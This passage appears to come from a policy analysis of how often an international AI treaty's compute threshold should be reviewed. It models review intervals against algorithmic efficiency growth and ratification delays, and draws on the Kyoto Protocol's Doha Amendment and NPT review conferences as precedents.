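In an invented example, a review costs $20 million and yearly harm rises by $40 million for each year since the last review. The best interval is one year, at a total cost of $40 million a year. If harm builds up sixteen times as fast, the best interval is three months and the total is $160 million a year. The interval shortens only fourfold because each extra review still costs $20 million. A move from threefold to sixteenfold efficiency growth is a much smaller change, since it makes halvings only about 2.5 times as frequent. If harm rises with the number of halvings, that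 move shortens the best interval by a factor of only 1.6.

A change lag adds hL to the yearly cost, whatever interval the parties choose. A one-year lag adds $40 million in the slower example and $640 million in the faster one. The $640 million is four times the combined cost of reviews and ageing rules, so here too, delay after a review can matter more than the time between reviews.

Harm may not rise in a straight line. It could be close to zero until a dangerous capability becomes available below the threshold and then jump, in which case the square-root rule offers no protection and the parties need the interval formula. Harm could also grow exponentially, for example if the number of groups able to build a dangerous model doubled at regular intervals. Let the yearly harm from a rule aged t years be k(e^(rt) − 1), where r is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor and k sets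 the scale. The best interval then satisfies

(rT − 1)e^(rT) + 1 = cr/k

If costs make 12 months the best interval at threefold growth, the best interval falls to about 6.5 months at sixteenfold growth and five months at sixtyfold. The square-root rule would give about 7.5 and six months, so reviews would be too infrequent.

Research on inspecting machinery suggests the same. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) compares a ship's usual inspection practice with the best fixed interval and a flexible schedule for each group of compartments. Both planned approaches saved substantial sums, and the flexible schedule cost least. The optimal number of inspections rose when the cost of a late repair grew more steeply with delay. Unlike damage to a coating, however, the harm from an outdated AI rule may be irreversible. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues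 that once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to prove to other states that every copy is gone. A later review could tighten the rule but could not remove the model, so the assumption that each review resets harm to zero is too optimistic.

Frequent reviews can also have drawbacks that c does not include. Harstad (2012) modelled countries that contribute to a shared harm, such as pollution, and invest in technology to reduce it. In the model, countries invest too little when a contract is short or close to expiry. In an earlier version of the analysis, short-term contracts could be worse than no cooperation, because countries expect others to exploit their investments in the next negotiation. These results concern the length of a contract, and a review does not end a treaty, but they would apply to reviews if governments or companies delayed spending on safety or inspection because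 they expected new terms soon.

State practice fits the broad logic. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested a random sample of international agreements and found that states limit an agreement's duration more often when uncertainty is high and less often when doing so is costly. An AI treaty would combine high uncertainty with expensive negotiations, so this pattern does not settle how often to reopen it. If the interval formula and the square-root rule give different answers, the parties should choose the shorter interval, because the interval that minimizes cost is no use if the treaty's rule fails before the next review produces a result.

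### Uncertain growth rates

Errors in the growth rate compound quickly. Suppose the parties expect threefold growth, assume a 12-month lag and choose a 13-month interval. The rule should then fall out of date by no more than a factor of ten. If the true rate is sixfold, the rule falls out of date by a factor of about 43 before its replacement binds. At sixteenfold, the factor is more than 300.

The estimate also depends on the capability chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated the halving time of the computation needed to reach a given accuracy on image recognition. It was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%. With a tenfold margin, those figures imply useful lives of about 26 months and two months. Erdil and Besiroglu presented the spread as a weakness of measuring progress at a single accuracy level, which is how a treaty threshold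 would measure it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reconstructed efficiency gains by removing individual improvements from small language models and extrapolating the results to larger ones. They could account for about 2.1-fold growth a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 2.8-fold growth that Ho's team had estimated. At 2.1-fold growth, a tenfold margin lasts 37 months instead of 25. But their result depends on the design used for comparison. A series of ever larger modern models appears to become 63% more efficient each year compared with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. Compared with a standard version of the transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM, the same series shows a constant twofold advantage.

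Efficiency gains may also differ by scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that one innovation might halve the computation needed for a small model and cut it tenfold for a very large one. It also notes that efficiency may improve faster for capabilities that models already have than for new ones. A compute threshold depends on the rate for existing capabilities, or catch-up, which could be much faster than an average over all models.

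A review timetable based on the central estimate of the growth rate will be too slow about half the time. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), a study of a related problem, found that a schedule performed better when it allowed for uncertainty about future costs. Its method uses the 95th percentile of the predicted cost, which the actual cost should exceed only one time in twenty. The parties could likewise choose a growth rate near the top of the plausible range and lengthen the interval if progress proved slower. At the top of Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains, fiftyfold a year, a tenfold margin lasts seven months. With a 12-month lag, no review interval would be short enough at that rate.

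Measurement error makes very frequent reviews less reliable. Koremenos, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, finds that uncertainty about how an agreement will divide its benefits makes states favour limited duration and renegotiation, while noise in the outcomes makes renegotiation less attractive. METR's measurements leave the position of the frontier uncertain by six months or more, so two reviews a few months apart could reach different conclusions about the state of AI even if it had not changed.

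### Sudden jumps

Steady growth is only an approximation. Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as "more punctuated than smooth", with long periods of small refinements and rare changes of design. Outside two large transitions, the improvements they tested or took from other studies made training only about 2.6 times as efficient at the scale of 2023 models. At that pace, a tenfold margin would last for decades. The figure is probably too low, because they left out improvements in training data and could not test every innovation, but it shows that progress in an ordinary year can differ greatly from the average.

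They also cite an estimate that the move from conventional models to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. A change of that size uses up a tenfold margin at once, while steady progress at threefold a year would take 25 months to do so.

The parties could reserve part of the margin for such a jump. If J is the largest jump they want to withstand, the formula becomes

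T ≤ d × log₂(M/J) − L

With M = 10 and J = 10, no room remains for ordinary growth. With M = 100, the parties recover the original 13-month interval at threefold growth and a 12-month lag. However, they would have to set the threshold at 10²⁴ operations instead of the 10²⁵ in the earlier example, which would subject many more models to the treaty. A fixed timetable also suits uneven progress poorly, since the parties meet even in quiet years and may have to wait after a breakthrough.

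### Growth that the treaty itself slows

A cap on training computation might slow the efficiency gains that make the cap obsolete. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models, an early transformer's advantage was about 350-fold. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, researchers who cannot carry out such runs may not discover or benefit from them. Gundlach's team concludes that regulatory limits on computation could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

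*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this idea. In its model, better algorithms raise capability only while developers have enough computation to exploit them, so capability eventually stops rising if computation stops growing. The paper also gives a reason to doubt this result. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models because computation was becoming plentiful. If computation were capped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on a small scale.

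Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computation used in the papers that introduced 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Researchers could still have produced about half of these innovations if their computation had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or if their hardware had been no more powerful than eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

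Barnett counted innovations without estimating how much each one improved efficiency, so the half that needed more computation could account for most of the gains. His figures also omit failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method works at scale. Gundlach's team measured gains but extrapolated from models far smaller than frontier models. Neither observed research under an actual cap. Barnett also found that the computation used in research on such innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap that would have had little effect in the past might have more effect later.

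If a cap halved the number of efficiency doublings each year, sixfold annual growth would fall to about 2.4-fold, and the longest interval with a tenfold margin and a 12-month lag would rise from three months to 19 months. The parties should not count on this slowdown when they set the first interval, because if they were wrong, the threshold would be too high. They could lengthen later intervals once measurements showed a slowdown. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research directly to restrain progress for more than a few months. Such restrictions would lengthen d, but they would be harder to verify than limits on large data centres.

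### Choosing the safety margin

M is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate because it depends on the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous capability, and nobody can be sure how large that run is before someone has done it. If the parties believe they have a tenfold margin when it is fivefold, they have one doubling time less than they think, or 7.6 months at threefold growth. With a 12-month lag, the longest interval falls from 13 months to between five and six.

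Scholefield and colleagues list proposed treaty thresholds of 10²¹ operations from Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ from Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ from Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. The gap between the highest and lowest equals more than eight years of efficiency gains at a threefold annual rate. A lower threshold allows more time between reviews, but it requires governments to check many models that pose little danger. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much unnecessary regulation to accept in exchange for less frequent reviews.

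Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. The threshold could stay where it is or rise if defences improve or regulators learn that some models are less dangerous than they feared. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, while better defences raise the computation needed to cause a given harm by half each year. The net rate is then twofold a year, and a tenfold margin lasts 40 months instead of 25.

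In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect developers with the most computation to stay ahead and to use their better models for defence, so they favour an agreement that governs the advancing frontier over one that enforces a fixed limit on capability. On that view, a late review wastes effort more than it creates danger. Even so, they expect countries to renegotiate continuously which chips need safeguards. Barnett objects that a dangerous model, once trained, can run on a small cluster that inspectors may never find. If he is right, stronger models elsewhere may not provide enough protection, and the margin has to be measured against a fixed level of danger.

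The parties also cannot widen the margin indefinitely by lowering the threshold. Barnett expects rules based on computation to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. At threefold growth a year, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²¹ after a little over eight years. At sixteenfold growth, the same drop would take about three years and four months, less than one NPT review cycle.

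## The delay between a review and a binding change

The interval formula depends on the change lag, which the calculations so far have assumed to be 6, 12 or 24 months. An actual lag can be measured for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Its emission targets for industrialised members ran out at the end of 2012. New targets became binding fifteen years after the decision to start talks on them.

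### Targets that end while the treaty continues

The Kyoto Protocol sets limits for a commitment period, a fixed number of years over which a country must keep its total emissions within one allowance. The first period ran from 2008 to 2012. Each industrialised country's allowance was five times a percentage, listed in Annex B of the treaty, of its emissions in a base year, normally 1990. Japan's percentage was 94, so over the five years it could emit about 4.7 times its 1990 total. A country could exceed its yearly average in one year and make up for it later, or buy unused allowances from another country.

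Only the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets had an end date, so it resembled a treaty with a sunset clause on one part. If the parties didn't agree on new targets, its institutions would continue but it would set no limits on emissions after 2012.

Article 3(9) of the *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1997) required the parties to set later targets by amending Annex B. They had to begin considering those targets at least seven years before the first commitment period ended, which meant by the end of 2005.

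The treaty gives no reason for the seven-year interval, but its slow amendment procedure suggests one. The secretariat must circulate a proposed text six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties try to reach consensus and, if that fails, can adopt the text by a three-quarters vote. No country can receive a target without its written consent. Three-quarters of all parties must then formally accept the amendment, which takes effect 90 days later and only for the parties that have accepted it.

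The Protocol's own history shows that seven years was not excessive. Governments adopted the Protocol in December 1997, and it took more than seven years to enter into force, in February 2005. That left them ten months to open the talks on time.

### Seven years of negotiation

The parties met the deadline with three weeks to spare. They were meeting in Montreal in late 2005, at what the environmental group Germanwatch noted was the first climate summit since the Protocol entered into force. On the last night, 9–10 December, they set up a working group open to all parties. Under the final draft in the UNFCCC's *Article 3, paragraph 9, of the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the group was to finish "in time to ensure that there is no gap" between the two periods. The UNFCCC is the Protocol's parent UN climate convention, and its secretariat serves both.

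The group first met in May 2006 and later agreed to deliver its results to the parties' conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. If the parties had adopted new targets there, governments would have had three years to ratify them. The group's UNFCCC work programme set aside four rounds of talks for 2009, but these were not enough. A draft decision in the UNFCCC's *Outcome of the work of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (2009) still described the parties as "determined" to avoid a gap. Raman reports in *Working groups to continue work and present results in 2010* that the parties asked the group to continue its work and report in 2010.

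The UNFCCC secretariat's *Legal considerations relating to a possible gap* (July 2010) explained that for new targets to apply from 1 January 2013, the UN had to receive acceptances from 143 of the 190 parties by 3 October 2012. National parliaments would have less than two years to approve the amendment if the parties adopted it at the end of 2010, and less than one year if they adopted it at the end of 2011.

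The parties to the Kyoto Protocol missed both dates. In Durban in December 2011, they decided that a second commitment period would begin on 1 January 2013, before they had agreed on its targets or length. They left the end date as either 2017 or 2020 and invited countries to submit their targets by May 2012 (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting*, 2012). But they did settle the accounting rules for forests and carbon markets. C2ES (2011), an American climate policy organisation, observed that the extra year would let governments study those rules before deciding how strict a target to accept.

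The parties adopted the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012, 24 days before the new period began. The text is in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2013). The amendment set targets for 37 countries and the European Union for 2013 to 2020, to cut their combined emissions to at least 18% below 1990 levels.

Some of the delay came from the bargaining. The footnotes to the targets show that governments made their offers conditional on what others did. The EU would cut emissions by 30% instead of 20% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and developing countries contributed adequately. Norway would raise its cut from 30% to 40% as part of a global agreement. A faster ratification procedure would not have resolved these disagreements.

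### Eight years of ratification

The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, circulated the amendment on 21 December 2012. The Protocol had 192 parties by then, so the amendment needed 144 acceptances, and the EU's own acceptance did not count towards that total, according to the UNFCCC.

Governments were slow to accept the Doha Amendment. It had 88 acceptances in mid-November 2017, almost five years after its adoption, according to the SDG Knowledge Hub's *Doha Amendment Reaches 88 Ratifications*. A year later it had 122, according to SDG Knowledge Hub figures. Nigeria submitted the 144th on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline, as Climate Home News reported in *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020).

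The depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), confirms that the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the eight years it governed. Because of the 90-day wait, an acceptance one day later would have brought it into force in 2021, after that period had ended.

Even governments that supported the amendment took years to accept it. The EU approved it on 13 July 2015, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission concerning the entry into force* (2020). Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden did not deposit their acceptances until 14 November 2017.

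The three-quarters rule made the wait longer. Since only 37 countries other than the EU had targets under the amendment, at least 107 of the 144 acceptances had to come from countries without them. Those governments had little reason to give the amendment parliamentary time. A simple majority of the parties had accepted by May 2018, so a majority rule would have brought it into force more than two years sooner. An AI treaty would face the same problem if it had many members, only a few of which hosted frontier developers, and counted every member's ratification equally.

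| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 10 December 2005 to 8 December 2012 | 7 years |
| Collecting acceptances | 8 December 2012 to 2 October 2020 | 7 years 10 months |
| Waiting period | 2 October to 31 December 2020 | 90 days |
| Total | 10 December 2005 to 31 December 2020 | 15 years |

Ratification, including the 90-day wait, took about 54% of the total time. It would have caused a gap even if the negotiators had finished on time. If the parties had adopted the amendment in Copenhagen in December 2009 and ratified it at the same pace, it would have entered into force in January 2018, five years late. For it to be in force by the start of 2013, they would have had to adopt it in December 2004, before the Protocol was in force.

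This calculation probably overstates the unavoidable delay, because governments might have ratified faster if they had faced a real deadline. But the negotiation alone took the seven years that Article 3(9) allowed, almost to the day, which left no time for ratification.

### What filled the gap

In its 2010 paper, the secretariat had examined several ways to avoid a gap. The parties could have changed the rules so that new targets took effect unless a country objected, but three-quarters of them would first have had to accept that change. An amendment to prolong the existing targets would have faced the same delay. A conference decision could have prolonged them at once, but only as a political commitment without legal force.

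States can also apply a treaty or an amendment provisionally, before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. States have used provisional application to prevent gaps between successive commodity agreements, such as those on tropical timber. It creates legal obligations, but only for states that consent, and some countries' domestic law forbids it. The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy trade and investment, therefore requires it only as far as a signatory's constitution and laws allow. The secretariat of the UN climate convention warned that such qualifications could leave it unclear what a state had to do.

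In Doha the parties allowed countries to apply the amendment provisionally by notifying the depositary. Countries that did not apply it provisionally were to carry out their commitments from 1 January 2013 "in a manner consistent with their national legislation or domestic processes". Under a stricter alternative in a 2012 draft (UNFCCC, 2012), a country that declared itself unable to apply the amendment provisionally would have had to start doing so once it deposited its own acceptance, without waiting for the other 143 acceptances.

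The parties also had to decide what to do with allowances left over from the first period. The Protocol let a country that emitted less than its limit keep the difference. Under the Doha rules, a country could put all its unused national allowances into a reserve, but could draw on them only if its emissions in the new period exceeded its new allowance. It could also carry over credits earned through emission-cutting projects, up to 2.5% of its original allowance for each type of credit.

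This carry-over preserved the value of cuts that countries had already made. It could also have weakened the new targets, because a country with a large surplus might sell it to one that was missing its target. The parties therefore capped purchases from other countries' reserves at 2% of the buyer's first-period allowance. The EU and six countries, including Japan, Norway and Switzerland, declared that they would not buy surplus allowances or would not use them to meet their targets. Ukraine recorded its objection to any limit on what it called "legitimately acquired sovereign property".

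### Who took no second target

Several large emitters did not take part. Japan and Russia had announced in December 2010 that they would not accept targets after 2012. Canada gave notice of withdrawal from the Protocol on 15 December 2011, and its departure took effect a year later, 16 days before the first period ended. New Zealand remained a party but chose a target under the UNFCCC instead of a binding one under the Protocol. The United States had never ratified the Protocol.

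The parties that stayed produced a small share of the world's emissions. The EU, Australia, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Monaco together produced about 13% of global carbon dioxide emissions in 2011, according to the Irish parliament's website (Oireachtas, 2012). That figure leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which also appear in the Doha table.

Japan, Russia and Canada had made their positions clear at least a year before the parties adopted the amendment, so slow ratification did not cause these losses. The end date made it easier for them to give up binding limits. Their targets were due to lapse, and no country could receive a new one without its consent, so Japan and Russia could do this without leaving the treaty or breaking it.

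### Whether the delay did any harm

The legal delay arguably made little practical difference. The countries with new targets had agreed to act on them from January 2013, and many already had domestic policies that led to the same result. EU legislation covered the same eight years. Australia's target was consistent with a cut it had already promised unconditionally by 2020. Carbon-market projects continued, and governments could calculate their allowances and report their emissions before the amendment entered into force.

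Emissions also suit this kind of improvisation, because a country's allowance covered the whole period and the accounting was done after the period ended. Under the Doha decision, a country could count credits from projects in developing countries towards its new target only once the amendment was in force for that country. The amendment entered into force on the final day of the period, which still left time to use the credits when settling the account.

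On a less favourable reading, the stopgaps preserved policies governments had already chosen but did little to bind those governments. A government that did not apply the amendment provisionally had no legal duty under the Protocol to meet its new target while it waited. Since the amendment binds only those that accept it, a government that expected to miss its target could delay ratifying until it knew the result.

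The delay also weakened enforcement. A country that exceeded its first-period allowance was supposed to lose part of its next one. The secretariat pointed out in 2010 that nobody could apply this penalty until the next period had legally begun.

The amendment contained a faster way to tighten targets. A country could propose a stricter target for itself three months before a conference. The proposal would succeed unless more than three-quarters of the parties voting objected, and the new target would bind from the following 1 January. But this procedure was part of the amendment, so it too entered into force only on the last day of the period. The parties had agreed to revisit their targets by 2014, and the procedure was not yet in force when they did.

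The favourable reading is probably right about emissions in the countries that stayed, since those countries limited emissions mainly through their own laws. It would be much less reassuring for AI, because a country that emits too much in 2014 can emit less in 2018, but a developer that trains a dangerous model while a new compute threshold awaits ratification cannot undo the training run. Provisional application could put the threshold into effect before ratification only in countries that already had the power to enforce it against companies.

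### How typical Kyoto is

Kyoto's long delay was not exceptional. An earlier amendment to the same treaty, adopted in November 2006, gave Belarus a target for the first period. Although it concerned only one country, it had not entered into force by December 2012, when that period was about to end. It also needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, so the delay did not depend only on how controversial or complicated the amendment was.

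The UNFCCC has an easier procedure for changing its list of industrialised countries. A change takes effect six months after the depositary announces it, except for parties that object. The parties added Malta in December 2009, and the change entered into force on 26 October 2010, according to the UNFCCC.

Changes that require ratification can also take effect quickly if fewer countries must ratify them. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed only 20 ratifications to limit a group of refrigerant gases. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 parties producing 55% of global emissions. Governments adopted it three years after the Doha Amendment, but it took effect four years before the amendment did. A 2005 amendment that extended the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material to cover material used and stored within countries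 needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties and took almost 11 years to enter into force.

| Change | Requirement for entry into force | Time from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Malta added to the UNFCCC list | No ratification, parties may opt out | 10 months |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | 11 months |
| Kigali Amendment | 20 parties | 2 years 2 months |
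| Belarus's Kyoto target | Three-quarters of parties | More than 6 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions | 7 years 2 months |
| Doha Amendment | Three-quarters of parties | 8 years |
| Nuclear material amendment | Two-thirds of parties | 10 years 10 months |

These cases are too few, and too different in subject, to give a reliable average. An average of completed changes would also underestimate the delay, because it would leave out amendments still waiting for ratifications. The cases do suggest that a high ratification threshold adds years. But the Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications and is still not in force, so a low threshold does not guarantee speed.

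### Realistic values for the change lag

Unlike the change lag, the lags in the table exclude negotiation time. A change to an AI treaty that needs full ratification would take about two years at best, with roughly one year for negotiation and another for ratification at the pace of the Paris Agreement. Comparable amendments that needed acceptance by two-thirds or three-quarters of a treaty's parties took more than six years after adoption to take effect, not counting negotiation. With a delay that long, a compute threshold with a tenfold margin would be obsolete long before its replacement took effect, even if efficiency grew only threefold a year.

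Provisional application removes most of the delay after an amendment is adopted, but it does not shorten the negotiation beforehand. Under the Doha decision, governments could begin applying the amendment 24 days after adopting it, but they had spent seven years negotiating the text. The last stage, from Durban to Doha, took one year, with the accounting rules already settled. A lag of about 12 months is therefore plausible for a narrow change to a well-prepared text, but only among states whose laws let them apply it before ratifying it.

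Decisions that need no ratification can take effect sooner, though they still require notice. Under Article 21(5), Kyoto's parties could amend its technical annexes, but not the emission targets, with six months' notice before the conference and six months afterwards for countries to opt out, so an amendment would take at least a year. The Doha procedure for stricter targets could take as little as four months if the conference met in December and the depositary announced the result before the new year. If the announcement came in January, the new target would not take effect for almost another year.

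For an AI treaty, a lag of six to 12 months is realistic for decisions of this kind if the parties accept short notice periods from the start. The six-month lag used in the earlier calculations is therefore achievable only for changes that governments have agreed in advance not to ratify individually.

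## Holding scheduled reviews more often

Yearly reviews would keep some AI rules up to date if governments could bring a change into force within six to 12 months. Governments would also have to prepare for the reviews, attend them and reach agreement. The NPT's record suggests that meeting more often does little to settle political disputes. The governments that maintain export-control lists update their rules every year, but their meetings cover a much narrower subject.

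### What a review cycle consumes

The NPT's parties normally meet in four years out of five. They skip the year after a review conference, hold a ten-day preparatory session in each of the next three years, and hold a four-week conference in the fifth. The preparatory committee, open to all parties, chooses officers, sets the agenda and begins discussing substantive issues, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026* by MP-IDSA, an Indian defence research institute.

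Much of the work takes place before delegates arrive, as governments settle their positions, coordinate with allies, and write working papers and reports on how they have carried out the treaty. In *Recommendations to the Preparatory Committee* (2023), the chair of an NPT working group proposed that governments submit national reports three months before the parties discuss them. Questions to the nuclear-weapon states would follow a month before the meeting, and UN staff would sort all proposals by theme two weeks before. That timetable suits one meeting a year, but if the parties met quarterly, the reports for each session would be due during the session before it.

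At the 2026 conference, three main committees each held seven formal meetings, and smaller bodies held eight more on topics such as disarmament and the Middle East, according to the United Nations transcript *(15th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). Delegates negotiated a common text at the same time.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had few people to follow up on its reviews. *Further strengthening the review process of the Treaty* (2010), a paper by Canada and 16 other states, noted that the treaty had no permanent staff of its own. Three UN officials handled it alongside other duties, and the UN assembled a task force of 10 to 12 people for each meeting. Outgoing chairs had no regular way to pass on what they had learned.

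The same paper put the cost of a full cycle, with 50 meeting days, at about $8.7 million. Documents accounted for $3.4 million, about three times as much as meeting services. A four-week conference every year, without preparatory sessions, would double the meeting days to 100 over five years. At the same daily rate, it would cost about $17 million, or roughly $18,000 a year for each of the 191 parties if they split it equally. Conference budgets would therefore hardly limit how often an AI treaty's parties could meet. These figures leave out officials' time, which is a larger part of the review cost in the square-root rule.

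### Three failed conferences

The eleventh NPT review conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and included diplomats from 130 states (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). It was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the statement and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

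The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had tried to make agreement easier by circulating an early draft, keeping the text short and holding speakers to strict time limits, much as the working group's chair had recommended in 2023. In an eyewitness account, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) writes that these methods brought the parties remarkably close to agreement. Viet dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries, but the parties still could not agree on the one about Iran. He closed the conference without putting the draft to a decision. In *No Consensus, Again*, Bandarra (2026) concludes that the new drafting methods did not overcome old political divisions.

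At the last meeting, the United States proposed a separate decision to adopt the draft's section on improving the review process. According to the United Nations, Japan supported this, but Russia rejected it and China objected to selecting one part of a package. The parties therefore could not agree even on how to improve reviews.

### Proposals to change the cycle

A day before the conference ended, the Netherlands asked on behalf of 31 states to hold the next one in 2030 instead of 2031. Two preparatory sessions would precede it instead of three. The first would take place in 2028, leaving 2027 free for preparation, and the second at least six months before the conference. The main aim was to return to the schedule that the pandemic had disrupted, under which conferences would have fallen in 2020, 2025 and 2030.

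The next morning Viet announced that the Dutch proposal had no consensus and that 2031 had the most support. The parties then adopted the later date, as the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026) records. The transcript does not include the objectors' names or reasons. Elbahtimy was surprised that the sponsors had presented the proposal, since basic consultations would have revealed the lack of consensus.

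It probably did not help that all but three of the sponsors were European and none was a nuclear-weapon state. But the idea had some support elsewhere. In March, twelve states had assumed that a conference would be held in 2030 in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). Seven of them, including Japan, Mexico and Nigeria, did not join the Dutch statement.

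Governments had tried to change the cycle before. In 2005, Canada argued that it was no longer enough for the parties to take decisions once every five years. In 2010, Canada and 16 other states proposed replacing most preparatory sessions with short yearly conferences that could take substantive decisions. The first two preparatory sessions rarely took such decisions, although the treaty did not forbid them from doing so. At a meeting reported by Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, a group suggested permanently removing the free year, which would shorten the cycle to four years.

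The table compares the load under each plan, assuming that sessions keep their usual length where a proposal does not change it.

| Arrangement | Meetings in a cycle | Meeting days | Days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual five-year cycle | Three preparatory sessions and a four-week conference | 50 | 10 |
| Canada and 16 other states | Three five-day yearly conferences, a seven-day preparatory session and a conference of three or four weeks | 37 or 42 | 7 or 8 |
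| Dutch proposal, 2026 to 2030 | Two preparatory sessions and a four-week conference | 40 | 10 |
| Permanent four-year cycle | Three preparatory sessions and a four-week conference | 50 | 12.5 |
| Full conference every year | One four-week conference | 20 | 20 |

Only the last two arrangements would add to the yearly load. The 2010 plan would have let the parties make decisions every year while meeting for fewer days, so meeting time cannot explain why it failed to replace the existing system.

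### Whether more meetings would have helped

After the pandemic delay, the parties dropped the usual year without a meeting and met every year from 2023 to 2026. The 2026 conference ended less than four years after the previous one, but its result was no better. The third preparatory session, in 2025, adopted neither recommendations nor its chair's draft decision on improving reviews, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations or a decision*. Wars in Ukraine and Iran would have made agreement difficult on any timetable, so this one cycle is only weak evidence that meeting more often doesn't help.

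More frequent reviews make a single failure less harmful, because the parties can try again after one year instead of five. If each review had an even chance of success, independent of the others, five yearly reviews would produce at least one agreement 97% of the time, compared with 50% for a single conference. But NPT results are not independent. The war in Ukraine divided the parties in both 2022 and 2026, and a dispute that lasts five years can block all five yearly reviews.

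Repeated failures at review conferences may also weaken a treaty. Viet called the third failure disastrous for the regime, and the American delegate suggested that review conferences might have lost their relevance. Some observers had argued beforehand that the treaty could function without an agreed document, because its legal obligations do not depend on one. Elbahtimy disagrees, arguing that a treaty also needs its members' continued political support. If he is right, failing every year could damage a treaty faster than failing every five years.

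Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that review conferences cannot be the main place to judge active crises, because a body that works by consensus will almost certainly deadlock when countries demand that it take sides in a war. It also notes that the 1985 conference succeeded even though nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had earlier destroyed a reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union had chosen to cooperate. Both that conference and the failed one in 2015 followed the usual five-year interval, which suggests that the great powers' willingness to agree mattered more than the interval.

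### Renegotiation fatigue

Renegotiation fatigue is the decline in attention, attendance and willingness to compromise when negotiations recur too often. It could arise because small delegations cannot keep up, meetings cost too much, delegates repeat old arguments or political leaders lose interest. These problems need different remedies. There is much better evidence about the load on governments than about how they respond to it.

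In *Measuring the Negotiation Burden of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2009), Muñoz, Thrasher and Najam counted the main meetings of ten leading environmental treaties from 1992 to 2007. The meetings totalled 1,626 days, according to the Pardee Center's *Pardee Researchers Publish Paper in Global Environmental Politics* (2009). They levelled off at about 115 days a year, and the number of decisions levelled off at about 185 a year. The combined yearly budgets of the treaties' secretariats rose from $8.2 million to $75.8 million.

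The average of 11.5 days per treaty is close to the NPT's ten days. One such treaty is manageable, but an official who attended every meeting of all ten treaties would spend almost half the working year in negotiations. Reviews of an AI treaty would add to each foreign ministry's existing workload. But the study measured how much governments met, so it does not show that attendance fell or that compromise became harder as the workload grew.

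Frequent meetings burden small delegations more than large ones. In *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*, Klöck and Castro (2022) report that larger delegations cope better with long, complex and technical climate talks, and examine whether outside experts, experience and coherence can make up for small numbers. If experience helps, regular meetings could benefit a small country that keeps sending the same people, even though each meeting strains its staff. The NPT working group's chair recommended financial help for states that cannot otherwise attend. About 60 NPT parties were absent in 2026, but that figure alone doesn't show whether frequent meetings kept them away.

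Unpaid bills are an equally uncertain sign of fatigue. In July 2024 the NPT's parties owed $610,781, according to the United Nations' *Financial report* (2024). About half was for a session due to open three days later, although a few debts dated from 1995. In May 2026 China called on the United States to pay $420,000 in contributions. The United States was seeking a new way to divide the nuclear-weapon states' share, which makes up 55% of the total. The dispute was over who should pay, and the United States could easily afford the sum.

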